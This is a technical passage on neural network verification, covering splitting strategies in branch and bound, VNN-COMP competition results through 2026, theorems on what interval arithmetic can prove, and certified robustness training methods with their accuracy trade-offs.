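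| Region | Input splitting, intervals | Input splitting, linear bounds | Neuron splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 ≥ 3.5 (A) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| y1 ≥ 2.5 (D) | 29 | 9 | 5 |
| y1 ≥ 2.1 | 125 | 25 | 5 |
| y1 ≥ 2.01 | 1,021 | 53 | 5 |
| y1 > 2 | never ends | never ends | 5 |

The last column stays at 5 because the relaxation is exact once both neurons have a fixed state. With input splitting, a ReLU can always switch within the boxes at the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their bounds stay slightly above 2 however small the boxes become.

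### Splitting neurons or inputs

Each branch splits a neuron at most once, so a search with k unstable neurons has at most 2ᵏ final subproblems, whatever the margin and the number of inputs. This makes neuron splitting a better fit for image classifiers than splitting the input ranges, because images have too many inputs to split. If the allowed change to the image is so small that only 20 neurons are unstable, there are at most about a million subproblems.

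Input splitting works better than fixing neurons when there are few inputs and many unstable neurons. Fixing one neuron makes that neuron exact but may do little for the others, while a smaller input box narrows the range of every neuron and can make many of them stable at once. Halving all five input ranges of an ACAS Xu network produces 32 subproblems, as many as fixing 5 of its 300 neurons can. If the outputs come very close to the region, though, input splitting may need a huge number of tiny boxes. It is also less reliable for deep networks, because the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with depth even when there is only one input.

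The choice also depends on how the verifier computes its bounds. Plain interval arithmetic can use a smaller input box directly, but a condition such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0 barely tightens its bounds. When both hidden neurons of the example network are on, their intervals are still [0, 2], and interval arithmetic still gives y1 ≤ 4, even though the network is affine on these inputs. Neuron splitting therefore needs a method that either carries formulas through the network, so that x2 cancels and leaves 2·x1, or includes the new inequalities in a linear program.

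Splitting neurons loses its main advantage in sigmoid and tanh networks because it never makes the bounds exact. A verifier can divide the range of a neuron's input repeatedly, but the function remains curved on each part.

A verifier can also combine the two kinds of split. Cutting the inputs a few times may stabilise most neurons, and splitting the rest then completes the proof without very small boxes.

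### Reusing what a search has ruled out

Verifiers often have to answer a series of similar questions about the same network. For example, they test one box size after another to find the largest change that leaves an image's label intact. Each search usually starts from scratch and may rule out the same combinations of neuron states as earlier searches. Elsaleh and colleagues avoid some of this repetition by storing conflicts, which are combinations that a search has already proved impossible for the given inputs and region.

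For region C (y1 ≥ 1.8) in the example network, one conflict is "h1 off and h2 off", because y1 is then 0. This conflict remains valid for every smaller input box and for every region inside C. A later search that sets h1 to off can therefore set h2 to on without computing any bounds.

A short conflict can exclude a large part of the search. With 20 unstable neurons, a conflict that involves three of them rules out 2¹⁷ of the 2²⁰ patterns, or one in eight. Elsaleh and colleagues pass the stored conflicts to a satisfiability solver, which uses only the neurons' on and off states, not the weights. At each step of branch and bound, the solver checks whether the conflicts rule out the current choices or force the state of any other neuron.

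Reusing conflicts is sound only when the network is the same and the new input set and output region lie inside the old ones. Suppose a verifier finds that a change of 0.1 can alter an image's label, then proves that a change of 0.05 cannot, and next tests 0.075. It can reuse the conflicts from 0.1, because the new box lies inside that one, but not those from 0.05. Input splitting meets the condition because both halves of a box lie inside it. A verifier that cuts the input box and then splits neurons in each half can therefore reuse all the conflicts it found for the whole box.

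Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou and tested it on three tasks: finding the largest safe change, verifying with input splitting, and finding a minimal set of input features that guarantees a given prediction. Reusing information that the verifier would otherwise discard made Marabou up to 1.9 times as fast. This gain is useful but small compared with the exponential growth in the number of patterns.

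## How the methods compare on shared test problems

The example network is too small to show how much computing time the methods need, so researchers compare their tools on the same larger networks and properties. The table lists what to expect from each family of methods for a network with m layers of n neurons. The operation counts ignore constant factors.

| Method | Operations per layer | What it loses | Activation functions | Complete? | Input sizes in use |
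|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | n² | all relations between neurons | any function with known bounds on an interval | no | up to about 30 with splitting, 3,072 for specially trained networks |
| Linear bounds | up to mn³ | the exact shape of unstable neurons | any function that two lines can enclose | for ReLU, with neuron splitting | 5 to 150,528 |
| Zonotopes | up to mn³ | the same | the same | for ReLU, with neuron splitting | 5 to 150,528 |
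| Star sets | as for zonotopes, for every star, plus linear programs | nothing, in the exact version | exact only for piecewise linear functions | yes, for ReLU | 5 to 5,376 |
| Mixed-integer programs and satisfiability solvers | no fixed number, exponential in the worst case | nothing | piecewise linear functions | yes, for ReLU | 5 to 784, more in combination with linear bounds |

An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so mn³ is 300 times n², and one pass with linear bounds takes about as much arithmetic as interval passes over 300 boxes. Eight rounds of halving split a box into 256 pieces, so linear bounds are worth using if they save about eight rounds.

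### ACAS Xu from 2017 to 2026

The ACAS Xu networks are the best test problem for tracking the field's progress, because almost every tool since Reluplex has been run on them. In 2017, Reluplex took from seconds to days per property, and it did not finish on some.

A year later, Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal, which combines symbolic intervals with input splitting, on a machine with 8 processor cores and no GPU. It settled 15 properties, ten of them from the Reluplex paper, and was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex. Symbolic intervals tightened the output bounds, so ReluVal needed to split the input into fewer pieces. The other network in these tests classified handwritten digits from 784 inputs. Splitting the input box helps little with that many inputs, and ReluVal proved robustness for only 39.4% of 5,000 images.

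Wang and colleagues report that Neurify, which followed in the same year, was on average 20 times faster than ReluVal and 5,000 times faster than Reluplex, again on 8 cores. Neurify made two changes to ReluVal's method at once, using tighter bounding lines and splitting neurons instead of inputs. The averages also cover more than ACAS Xu, since the tests included six types of property on nine networks. They can't simply be multiplied (200 times 20 is 4,000, not 5,000), and a few problems with very large speed-ups can dominate them. Still, the gains are too large to be an accident of the test set.

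In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 combinations of network and property within the 116-second limit: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and the newcomer Vibecheck. According to the run times that Ladner and colleagues published, α,β-CROWN took less than three seconds on most combinations. One of the hardest, a case of property 2, took each tool between 13 and 18 seconds.

These results also fill gaps in the older ones. Reluplex ran out of time on property 7, but α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds, which shows that the property is false. NeuralSAT and nnenum found none within the time limit. Property 3 holds on the 42 networks that Katz and colleagues tested, but the other three networks violate it.

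Some of the progress since 2017 comes from hardware. Most tools in 2026, including the three that solved everything, ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. But networks this small don't require a GPU. The tool nnenum, which uses star sets, ran without one and proved all 139 properties that hold.

### The yearly competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run since 2020. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The time limits in a benchmark can total at most six hours, which is why each of the 186 ACAS Xu instances has a limit of 116 seconds. Each team chooses one of several cloud machines of equal cost, some with a GPU and others with more processors. The organisers measure how long each tool takes to start and allow for it.

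Tools earn points for correct answers and receive a large penalty for wrong ones, but speed does not affect the score. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and add up the results. Benchmarks go into the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for them, and into an extended track otherwise.

In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won with 1,567 of 1,600 possible points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430, PyRAT with 1,228 and CORA with 987. Kaulen and colleagues calculated the ranking twice, because some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. When they accepted outputs that missed the region by up to a millionth, nnenum and NNV swapped places, and the number of faulty results from SobolBox rose from 55 to 437.

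The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The table shows ten of the tools. A faulty result is a wrong answer or a claimed violation without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Main method | Solved, of 3,373 | Faulty | Score, of 2,400 | ACAS Xu, of 186 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds | 3,164 | 1 | 2,344 | 186 |
| Vibecheck | several combined | 3,108 | 0 | 2,279 | 186 |
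| PyRAT | zonotopes | 2,679 | 0 | 1,814 | 186 |
| NeuralSAT | satisfiability search with enclosures | 2,637 | 94 | 1,726 | 183 |
| NNV | star sets | 1,991 | 0 | 1,150 | 177 |
| CORA | zonotopes | 1,776 | 1 | 1,056 | 184 |
| SuperSimple | linear bounds, no splitting | 1,551 | 14 | 665 | 92 |
| nnenum | star sets | 1,378 | 58 | 489 | 183 |
| SobolBox | sampling | 559 | 2 | 451 | 157 |
| Agate | intervals, input splitting | 254 | 955 | 0 | 85 |

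Vibecheck is a new tool that two developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It combines linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programs with a branch-and-bound search on the GPU. It came within 3% of the winner and produced no faulty results, which suggests that the known methods are now understood well enough to be reassembled quickly.

CORA uses zonotopes with input refinement. Koller and colleagues describe it as competitive with the top-ranking tools on benchmarks from the 2024 competition. The official results are consistent with this on small problems such as ACAS Xu, where CORA missed only two instances. It came sixth overall in 2026, partly because it had results on only 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks.

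### Where splitting the input box still wins

α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and CORA can split both inputs and neurons, but their teams do not name the benchmarks on which they use each kind of split. Agate gives the clearest evidence, because it splits only inputs. Its developer, David Shriver, combined plain interval arithmetic with input splitting and a simple search for counterexamples. A late bug spoiled the counterexamples, which accounts for its score of zero, but not its proofs.

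SuperSimple is meant to show how much a tool can settle without splitting. It searches for a counterexample by gradient, computes linear bounds once with fixed slopes and once with optimised ones, and then stops. The table compares how many properties SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN proved. The third column gives the count for α,β-CROWN, which proved every property that holds on these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Properties that hold | Agate | SuperSimple |
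|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 85 | 54 |
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 30 | 418 | 162 | 161 |
| Aircraft taxiing (LinearizeNN) | 4 | 59 | 0 | 14 |
| Safety certificates for control (cersyve) | 2 to 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

On ACAS Xu, crude bounds combined with splitting did better than good bounds alone. Agate's success varied widely by property, however. It proved at least 81 of the 84 cases in which properties 3 and 4 hold, but only 3 of the 45 cases of property 1 and none of the 6 cases of property 2. The networks are the same, so the difference comes from the width of the initial input box. Properties 3 and 4 allow only a narrow range of positions, while properties 1 and 2 allow the intruder to be in any direction and on any heading.

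A proof usually took Agate 23 to 25 seconds and α,β-CROWN less than two. Agate's times hardly vary between instances, so most of its time probably goes to a fixed setup step and depends little on the number of boxes.

On the sentence classifier, the two counts are almost equal, which suggests that both tools proved the same easy cases and that splitting 30 inputs added almost nothing. The zeros in the last two rows are harder to interpret because Agate is an early version that does not support every operation in the competition's networks, so some of its failures may not be due to loose bounds. Its 85 proofs on ACAS Xu are best read as a minimum for what plain intervals can prove there in two minutes.

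A problem with few inputs can still be hard. In one benchmark, the task is to check whether a controller for a small flying robot always steers it back towards a stable state. The controller's network has six inputs and, according to the competition's overview, only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances. PyRAT, which solved every ACAS Xu instance, found 8 counterexamples here but proved none of the 68 properties that hold.

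### What the rankings measure

Every benchmark counts for 100 points regardless of its size, so one instance is worth about 8 points in the cersyve benchmark, which has 12 instances, and less than a tenth of a point in the sentence classifier benchmark, which has 1,080. The total also depends on how many benchmarks a tool can read, since it gets no points for the others. The tool Bright came seventh with 1,001 points, but it earned them on only 11 benchmarks, an average of 91 each. A reader whose network resembles one of the benchmarks learns more from the results for that benchmark than from the total.

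Penalties changed the ranking near the top. NeuralSAT had 86 faulty results on the sentence classifier and 8 on a benchmark with planted counterexamples, so it scored zero on both. If those 94 results had counted as "unknown", it would have scored about 1,866 points and taken third place from PyRAT. Whether the penalty is too harsh depends on what the tool is for. A verifier that is sometimes wrong is a poor basis for a safety case, but many of these faults may be missing or badly formatted counterexamples rather than false proofs.

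Tools can also score points for answers that are not proofs, so the ranking can mislead an engineer who needs a guarantee. SobolBox samples the network at many inputs, improves the most extreme outputs with an optimiser, and reports "avoided" if the resulting range misses the region. This range lies inside the true one, so the method gives no guarantee, and its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu, SobolBox gave 115 such answers, all correct, and scored 84 points, while Agate's 85 proofs scored nothing because of the bug.

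The results on the benchmark of vision transformers, which are image classifiers built from the same components as language models, are more puzzling. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. Nobody has shown that any of ACT's results there are wrong, but they resemble Marabou's unsound results on a vision transformer benchmark in 2023, and ACT had ten faulty results on other benchmarks in 2026. The benchmark can't show whether ACT's proofs are correct, because its creators removed almost every instance with a known counterexample. ACT's results also affect the other tools' scores, which are scaled to its total. α,β-CROWN therefore got only 61.5 points on this benchmark, which accounts for most of the 56 points it lost overall.

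The time limit can change a tool's results. SobolBox took between 65 and 70 seconds for nearly all its "avoided" answers on ACAS Xu, so a 60-second limit would have removed most of them. Agate would have lost at least eight proofs under that limit. The leading tools' results would have stayed the same on this benchmark, which has become too easy to separate them. Ladner and colleagues' results include two new benchmarks that test harder properties of ACAS Xu networks, using a format that can describe properties of several networks at once. On one of these, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances and CORA solved 32.

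The choice of instances matters at least as much. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, some with collaborators. For its two benchmarks of residual networks, it left out images that plain CROWN could verify. This filter makes the benchmarks better tests of advanced methods and explains why SuperSimple, which starts with CROWN, proved nothing on either. On a malware classifier without such a filter, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances. One could draw opposite conclusions from these two results about how useful linear bounds are without splitting.

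Even the way a network is written down affects the outcome. ReluSplitter, a program by Li and Nguyen, takes a network and property from an older benchmark and rewrites the network to have more unstable neurons, without changing its function or the correct answer. On a benchmark of 120 instances that mixes original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120, PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple solved 52.

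### How large the networks can be

The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. These results show that the tools can prove some properties of a network that people have used in practice. But 18 properties that differ widely in how many pixels may change are little evidence of how large a change the tools could handle on an arbitrary photograph.

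Tools can handle networks with tens of millions of parameters if the networks have few inputs. One benchmark has networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero, and five tools solved all 32 instances. The image generator with five inputs is harder, but α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 20 of its 21 instances. Activation functions other than ReLU don't by themselves prevent tools from solving a problem. On a power grid benchmark that uses sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines, α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 instances.

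Tools can fail on networks much smaller than VGG-16. The vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, about 1,800 times fewer, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 instances undecided. No tool proved any property of the traffic sign classifiers, which have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters and reduce many of their internal values to −1 or 1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and the other nine remain undecided.

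Another benchmark consists of six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained with methods meant to make verification easier. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties of each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. It timed out on 5% of them overall and on 14% for the worst network. For the competition he then picked 60 instances, including 18 that had timed out, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60. The 5% timeout rate is a better guide to how the tool will do on a typical image, but an engineer who needs an answer for every image will also face hard cases like those in the competition set.

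Finding counterexamples scales to larger problems than proving that none exist. On a benchmark from Collins Aerospace with 1.2 million input values, four tools found a counterexample for all six instances. Searching for a counterexample takes little more than running the network many times, while proving that none exists requires bounding every neuron that might switch.

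## What interval arithmetic can prove in principle

Plain interval arithmetic proves little about most large image classifiers, but Gowal and colleagues found that on networks trained for the purpose, it proves nearly as much as a far slower solver. The output box therefore depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. This raises the question of whether a network with tight boxes always exists, and whether training can find it.

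### One function, two networks

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives two ReLU networks that compute the same function. The function equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0 for larger x. For the input interval [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives an output range of [0, 1.5] for one network and the true range, [0, 1], for the other.

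We can improve the example network in a similar way by adding a layer that computes 2 − ReLU(2 − y1), which caps y1 at 2. On the input square y1 never exceeds 2, so the outputs do not change, but the bounds become tighter. The computed interval for y1 is [0, 4], so 2 − y1 lies in [−2, 2], its ReLU lies in [0, 2], and the new output lies in [0, 2]. This is the true range, and a single box now excludes regions A and D.

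We could choose this cut-off only because we already knew the maximum. The cut-off also tightens the bound on only some boxes. If x1 lies between −0.5 and 0 and x2 between −1 and 1, the true maximum of y1 is 1, but the upper bound is 2 with or without the extra layer. A network with tight bounds on every box needs many cut-offs at different heights.

### A network with tight boxes always exists

Baader and colleagues proved that such a network exists for every continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose computed interval F(B) satisfies

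[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ F(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ]

for every box B in that set, where l and u are the lowest and highest values of f on B. If B is a single point, this is the classical universal approximation theorem, which guarantees a network that stays within δ of f.

The interval encloses the network's outputs, which may differ slightly from those of f. One of the paper's illustrations uses f(x) = 3x − x³ and a tolerance of δ = 1.6. On the box from −1 to 1, f ranges from −2 to 2, while the network's interval is [−2, 1.2]. The interval's upper bound is 0.8 below the maximum of f, and this difference is within the tolerance.

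The proof builds the network in five steps:

1. Cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2.
2. Lay a grid over the inputs, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring grid points.
3. For each slice, list the grid boxes on which f lies above the slice. For each of them, build an indicator, a small network that outputs 1 inside the grid box, drops to 0 before the next grid points, and has computed bounds that never leave [0, 1].
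4. Add up the indicators of each slice and cut off the sum s at 1 by computing 1 − ReLU(1 − s).
5. Multiply each result by δ/2 and add them all to the minimum of f.

The list in step 3 has to include grid boxes made up of many cells. Suppose f lies well above a slice throughout an input box that spans several cells. If every indicator covered only one cell, each would be 0 somewhere in the input box, so interval arithmetic would give their sum a lower bound of 0, even if at every point some indicator equals 1. An indicator that covers the whole input box has the interval [1, 1], so the sum is at least 1, and the cut-off makes it exactly 1.

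Slices well above the highest value of f on the input box give exactly 0 in the same way. Errors can come only from slices close to the lowest or highest value. There are at most two of these at each end, and each contributes at most δ/2, so each bound is off by at most δ.

In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang and colleagues extended the theorem to squashable activation functions. A function is squashable if it never decreases and levels off at different values on the left and right, or if copies of it can be combined into a function that does. The sigmoid and tanh meet the first condition. ReLU meets the second because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0, and stays there.

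Such a function becomes close to a step from 0 to 1 when its input is multiplied by a large number. The difference between two shifted steps is an indicator for an interval. Adding the interval indicators for all coordinates and applying another step that responds only if all of them are close to 1 gives an indicator for a box. A sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, so this proof uses thinner slices, of height δ/3, to leave room for the extra error. The theorem cannot hold for polynomial activation functions, because networks built from them do not even satisfy the classical approximation theorem.

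### The size of the construction

The number of indicators grows exponentially with the number of inputs. On a grid with 10 intervals per side, there are 55 ways to choose where a grid box starts and ends along one axis, so there are 55ᵐ grid boxes for m inputs. Wang and colleagues' construction uses 4m + 2 ReLUs per indicator, compared with 10m − 3 in the original. A slice can need up to 3,025 indicators and about 30,000 ReLUs with two inputs, and up to 11 billion ReLUs with five. For the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, there are about 10¹³⁶⁴ grid boxes.

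A particular function may need far fewer indicators, since each slice uses only the grid boxes on which f is high enough. But no construction can be efficient for all functions unless P equals NP, because running interval arithmetic on the finished network would approximate the range of f, and approximating that range is NP-hard. This difficulty remains even when the construction starts from a network that is already robust.

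Baader and colleagues conclude from their theorem that for any accurate network, there is an equally accurate one that interval arithmetic can verify as well as a complete verifier can verify the first. They infer that if training fails to find this second network, either the chosen network was too small or the optimiser failed. This is correct up to the theorem's tolerance, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a network of practical size to be large enough.

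### Three points that no network can settle

Two years later, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved results that seem to support the opposite conclusion. The first concerns three points on a line, labelled −1 at x = −2, +1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 2. The network classifies each point by the sign of its single output.

The points are 2 apart, so boxes around them with any radius less than 1 do not overlap. A network is completely provable on these points if, for every radius less than 1, interval arithmetic gives an output interval with the correct sign for the box around each point. Mirman and colleagues proved that no ReLU network has this property, however many layers it has and however they are connected.

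A network can give the right outputs even when interval arithmetic can't prove it. The function 1 − |x| is positive between −1 and 1 and negative beyond, and a network with two hidden neurons computes it as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). On the box from −r to r, both ReLUs have the interval [0, r], so the output interval is [1 − 2r, 1]. Interval arithmetic therefore fails to prove that the output is positive on this box once r reaches 0.5, although it is positive for every r below 1.

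To see why every network fails at some radius, suppose that one is completely provable. Its output is positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it is 0 at both −1 and 1. By Mirman and colleagues' main theorem, whenever a network sends several inputs to the same output, some box strictly inside the bounding box of those inputs has a computed output interval containing that output. Here, some interval [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 has a computed output interval containing 0. A box of radius less than 1 around the middle point contains [a, b]. By inclusion monotonicity, its output interval also contains 0, so the proof fails for that box.

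The proof of the main theorem covers the basic operations of a network one at a time. Addition is the clearest example. If several pairs of numbers have the same sum, the centre of their bounding box also has that sum. In the network for 1 − |x|, the hidden neurons are (0, 1) at x = −1 and (1, 0) at x = 1. Both pairs add up to 1, which gives the output 0, and so does the centre of their bounding box, (0.5, 0.5). No input produces this pair, but the hidden box for inputs from −0.5 to 0.5 contains it because of the dependency problem. A second lemma is used to trace such points back through earlier layers to a box of inputs.

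The theorem depends on the activation function. If a network used the absolute value as an activation, interval arithmetic would give 1 − |x| the exact range [1 − r, 1], and the proof would succeed for every r below 1. Mirman and colleagues note that their theorems do not apply to such functions, though in preliminary experiments these functions made neither training nor proofs easier.

### Why the two theorems are compatible

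For any one radius below 1, some network does allow a proof. Consider the functions

f(x) = 1 − s·ReLU(x − a) − s·ReLU(−x − a), where s = 1/(1 − a).

All of them are positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside. Raising the threshold a keeps both ReLUs at zero on a larger part of the middle box but makes the slopes near the box's edges steeper.

| Threshold a | Slope s | Proof succeeds for every radius below |
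|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 |

Under the positive theorem, we can choose the network after fixing the tolerance. On the box from −r to r, the lowest value of 1 − |x| is 1 − r, so any tolerance smaller than that gets the sign right. As r approaches 1, the tolerance has to shrink to zero, and each smaller tolerance may require a different network. Complete provability requires one network that works for all these radii. Wang and colleagues' version for classifiers avoids this problem by assuming that f is never on the decision boundary in any of the boxes.

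The negative theorem also covers only a single interval calculation. If we split the middle box of the first network at x = 0, only one ReLU varies on each half, and the output interval is exactly [1 − r, 1]. One bisection therefore completes the proof for every radius below 1.

When Mirman and colleagues published their results, provable accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 was only 60.5%, while ordinary accuracy exceeded 95%. The more likely explanations for this gap are the size of a network that interval arithmetic could verify and the difficulty of finding its weights. Mirman and colleagues argue that their results help to explain the gap, but the three-point theorem does not support that claim. A robustness benchmark fixes one radius, and if the boxes around differently labelled images do not touch, the positive theorem guarantees that some network can be verified at that radius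 with interval arithmetic.

### Many points and one hidden layer

The second negative theorem requires proofs at only one radius, α. It places points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels that alternate between −1 and 1. The network must output each point's label exactly, and interval arithmetic must prove the correct sign on the box of radius α around each point. No ReLU network with one hidden layer can meet both requirements for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, where ⌈2/α⌉ is 2/α rounded up. That is 9 or more points for α = 0.5, and 25 or more for α = 0.1.

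A zigzag network shows why more points make the proof harder. Its slope alternates between 1 and −1. It has a ReLU of weight 1 starting at the first point and another of weight −2 or 2 starting at each later turn. Each ReLU stays on once the input has passed its starting point, so at the last of k points the absolute weights add up to 2k − 3, although the true slope is only 1 or −1. Interval arithmetic multiplies the radius α by this sum, so the proof succeeds only if α(2k − 3) is less than 1. With 9 points, the radius must be below 1/15.

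Arranging the neurons differently can reduce this sum but cannot prevent it from growing. Each change from falling to rising requires the slope to increase by at least 2, and each ReLU is on everywhere to one side of its turning point. Mirman and colleagues show that with ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, the absolute weights active at one end of the row must add up to more than 2/α. The output interval there has a radius greater than 1, which is too much for an output of −1 or 1. (The full proof also allows for an interval whose centre differs from the output at the point.)

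Deeper networks can avoid this growth because later layers can cut off the accumulated excess. On a box of radius α around any of the points, the zigzag stays at least 1 − α away from zero. By the positive theorem, for any number of points, some deep network follows the zigzag closely enough for interval arithmetic to prove every sign. Depth therefore matters here, although a single hidden layer is enough for classical approximation.

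### Training on the output box

To train a network for interval proofs, one computes its output box during training and adjusts the weights to improve the bounds. For an image with the correct class c, let mi be the computed lower bound on the score of c minus the score of a rival class i, over all allowed changes to the image. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, give the usual loss in the form

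loss = ln(1 + sum of exp(−mi) over the rival classes).

This is the standard classification loss with each margin replaced by its worst computed value, so it is never smaller than the true worst-case loss. Gradient descent on it raises the values mi that the later check uses, and the proof succeeds exactly when every mi is positive. If the loss for an image falls below ln 2, about 0.69, the sum of the exponentials is below 1. Each term is then below 1, so every mi is positive and the proof succeeds for that image.

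The loss penalises weights whose effects cancel, such as those of x2 in the example network, because the bounds depend on the weights' absolute values. Training could remove the excess in y1 by setting both weights of x2 to zero. Then y1 would be 2·ReLU(x1), and its computed range would be exactly [0, 2]. But this would also change the function, so that the input (0, 1) would give 0 instead of 1.

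The evidence about weights in real networks is indirect. Mao and colleagues found that bounds were almost perfectly tight on very small input boxes after interval training, which suggests that this training pushes networks towards weights that rarely cancel. Such weights are a small subset of all possible weights, which helps to explain the loss of accuracy.

An untrained network also has enormous output boxes, because the excess grows from layer to layer. Melis and colleagues describe a remedy by Shi and colleagues, who choose initial weights that make the boxes grow at a constant rate and add penalty terms to stabilise early training.

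### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Training with interval bounds has produced better networks than training with linear bounds or zonotopes, even though interval bounds are usually the loosest of the three and so the furthest from the true worst case. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) attributes this to the continuity and sensitivity of the bounds as functions of the weights.

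CROWN's bounds can jump, because its lower line for an unstable ReLU switches from slope 1 to slope 0 as soon as the upper input limit u falls below |l|, where l is the lower limit. Suppose l = −1 and u = 1. The line with slope 1 gives a lower bound of −1 on the output. If a tiny change in the weights reduces u to 0.999, the slope becomes 0 and the lower bound jumps to 0. The interval lower bound is 0 before and after the change. Gradient descent uses the gradient of the loss at the current weights, which does not show that such a jump is nearby.

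DeepZ, the zonotope method, has continuous bounds, but they are highly sensitive to changes in the weights. The slope and width of the band around each unstable ReLU are quotients computed from that neuron's bounds, which depend on similar quotients in earlier layers. In experiments on handwritten digits, *On the Paradox of Certified Training* found high sensitivity very early in training and offered this as the reason DeepZ trains poorly despite its tight bounds.

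If this explanation is right, the problem is in the optimisation, and tight bounds might still train good networks if the optimisation improved. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) cites work that finds that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, and that tries to overcome the difficulties in training them.

### Mixing interval bounds with attacks

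Training purely on interval bounds costs a lot of ordinary accuracy. Training on attacked images costs much less, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about the resulting networks. Recent methods combine the two. The simplest, MTL-IBP, minimises

(1 − κ)·(loss on an attacked image) + κ·(loss on the output box),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. Another method, SABR, computes interval bounds only on a smaller box around the attacked image, inside the full box of allowed changes. Neither loss is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst case. This is acceptable because the guarantee comes from a verifier after training.

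AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, replaces the first term. They first train a teacher network on attacked images. They then train a second network, the student, to take an attacked image and reproduce the class probabilities that the teacher gives for the original image. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 5%, the student's scores for the two should differ by ln 18, or about 2.9. The ordinary loss would keep decreasing as the difference grew. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes training smoother. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, also uses a teacher, but trains the student to match the values in the teacher's last hidden layer.

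The interval term needs very little weight. On TinyImageNet, a set of photographs with more classes, Melis and colleagues varied κ between 0.0005 and 0.05. As κ fell, ordinary accuracy rose. Certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the label is correct and stays correct, also rose at first, then dropped sharply. Branch and bound can verify networks trained this way, but a single box may not. The certified figures for AD-CERT were produced with α,β-CROWN.

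### What the guarantees cost in accuracy

The table shows CIFAR-10 results, in percent, for changes of up to 2/255 and 8/255 in every pixel value. The CC-Dist figures are De Palma's averages over six training runs, and the rest come from Melis and colleagues' comparison.

| Training method | Ordinary, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Ordinary, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images only (AD-CERT's teacher) | 88.67 | about 0 | 73.55 | about 0 |
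| Interval bounds only | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 | 64.43 | 55.18 | 35.05 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet (not a ReLU network) | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the ReLU networks at both radii, but its lead is small. At 8/255, the 95% confidence interval for CC-Dist is ±0.5 points, and a second AD-CERT network reached 35.60%. The two papers also used different verifiers. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist with their own teacher, it reached only 59.80% at 2/255, though they say more tuning might have narrowed the gap.

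The teacher's zeros are estimates based on the first ten images, none of which α,β-CROWN could verify within 1,000 seconds. A strong set of attacks failed on 72.41% of the test images at 2/255, so the teacher may be robust on many images even though no one has been able to prove it. The AD-CERT network's ordinary accuracy is 9.46 points lower than the teacher's at 2/255 and 19.86 points lower at 8/255.

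Better verifiers would raise the certified accuracy of the AD-CERT networks only slightly. The same attacks failed on 68.39% of the images at 2/255 and on 36.69% at 8/255. No verifier could certify more than these shares, which are only 3.3 and 0.9 points above the certified accuracies. The low certified accuracy at 8/255 is therefore almost entirely due to the networks rather than the verifier.

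Progress has been uneven. At 2/255, the solver in Gowal and colleagues' 2018 tests certified about 50% of the images, so certified accuracy has risen by about 15 points. At 8/255, Baader and colleagues quote 32.04% from the same work as the best result of its time, less than 4 points below AD-CERT. The additions to plain interval training have mainly recovered ordinary accuracy at this radius. (The 60.5% that Mirman and colleagues quoted in 2021 comes without a radius, but it must refer to a small one.)

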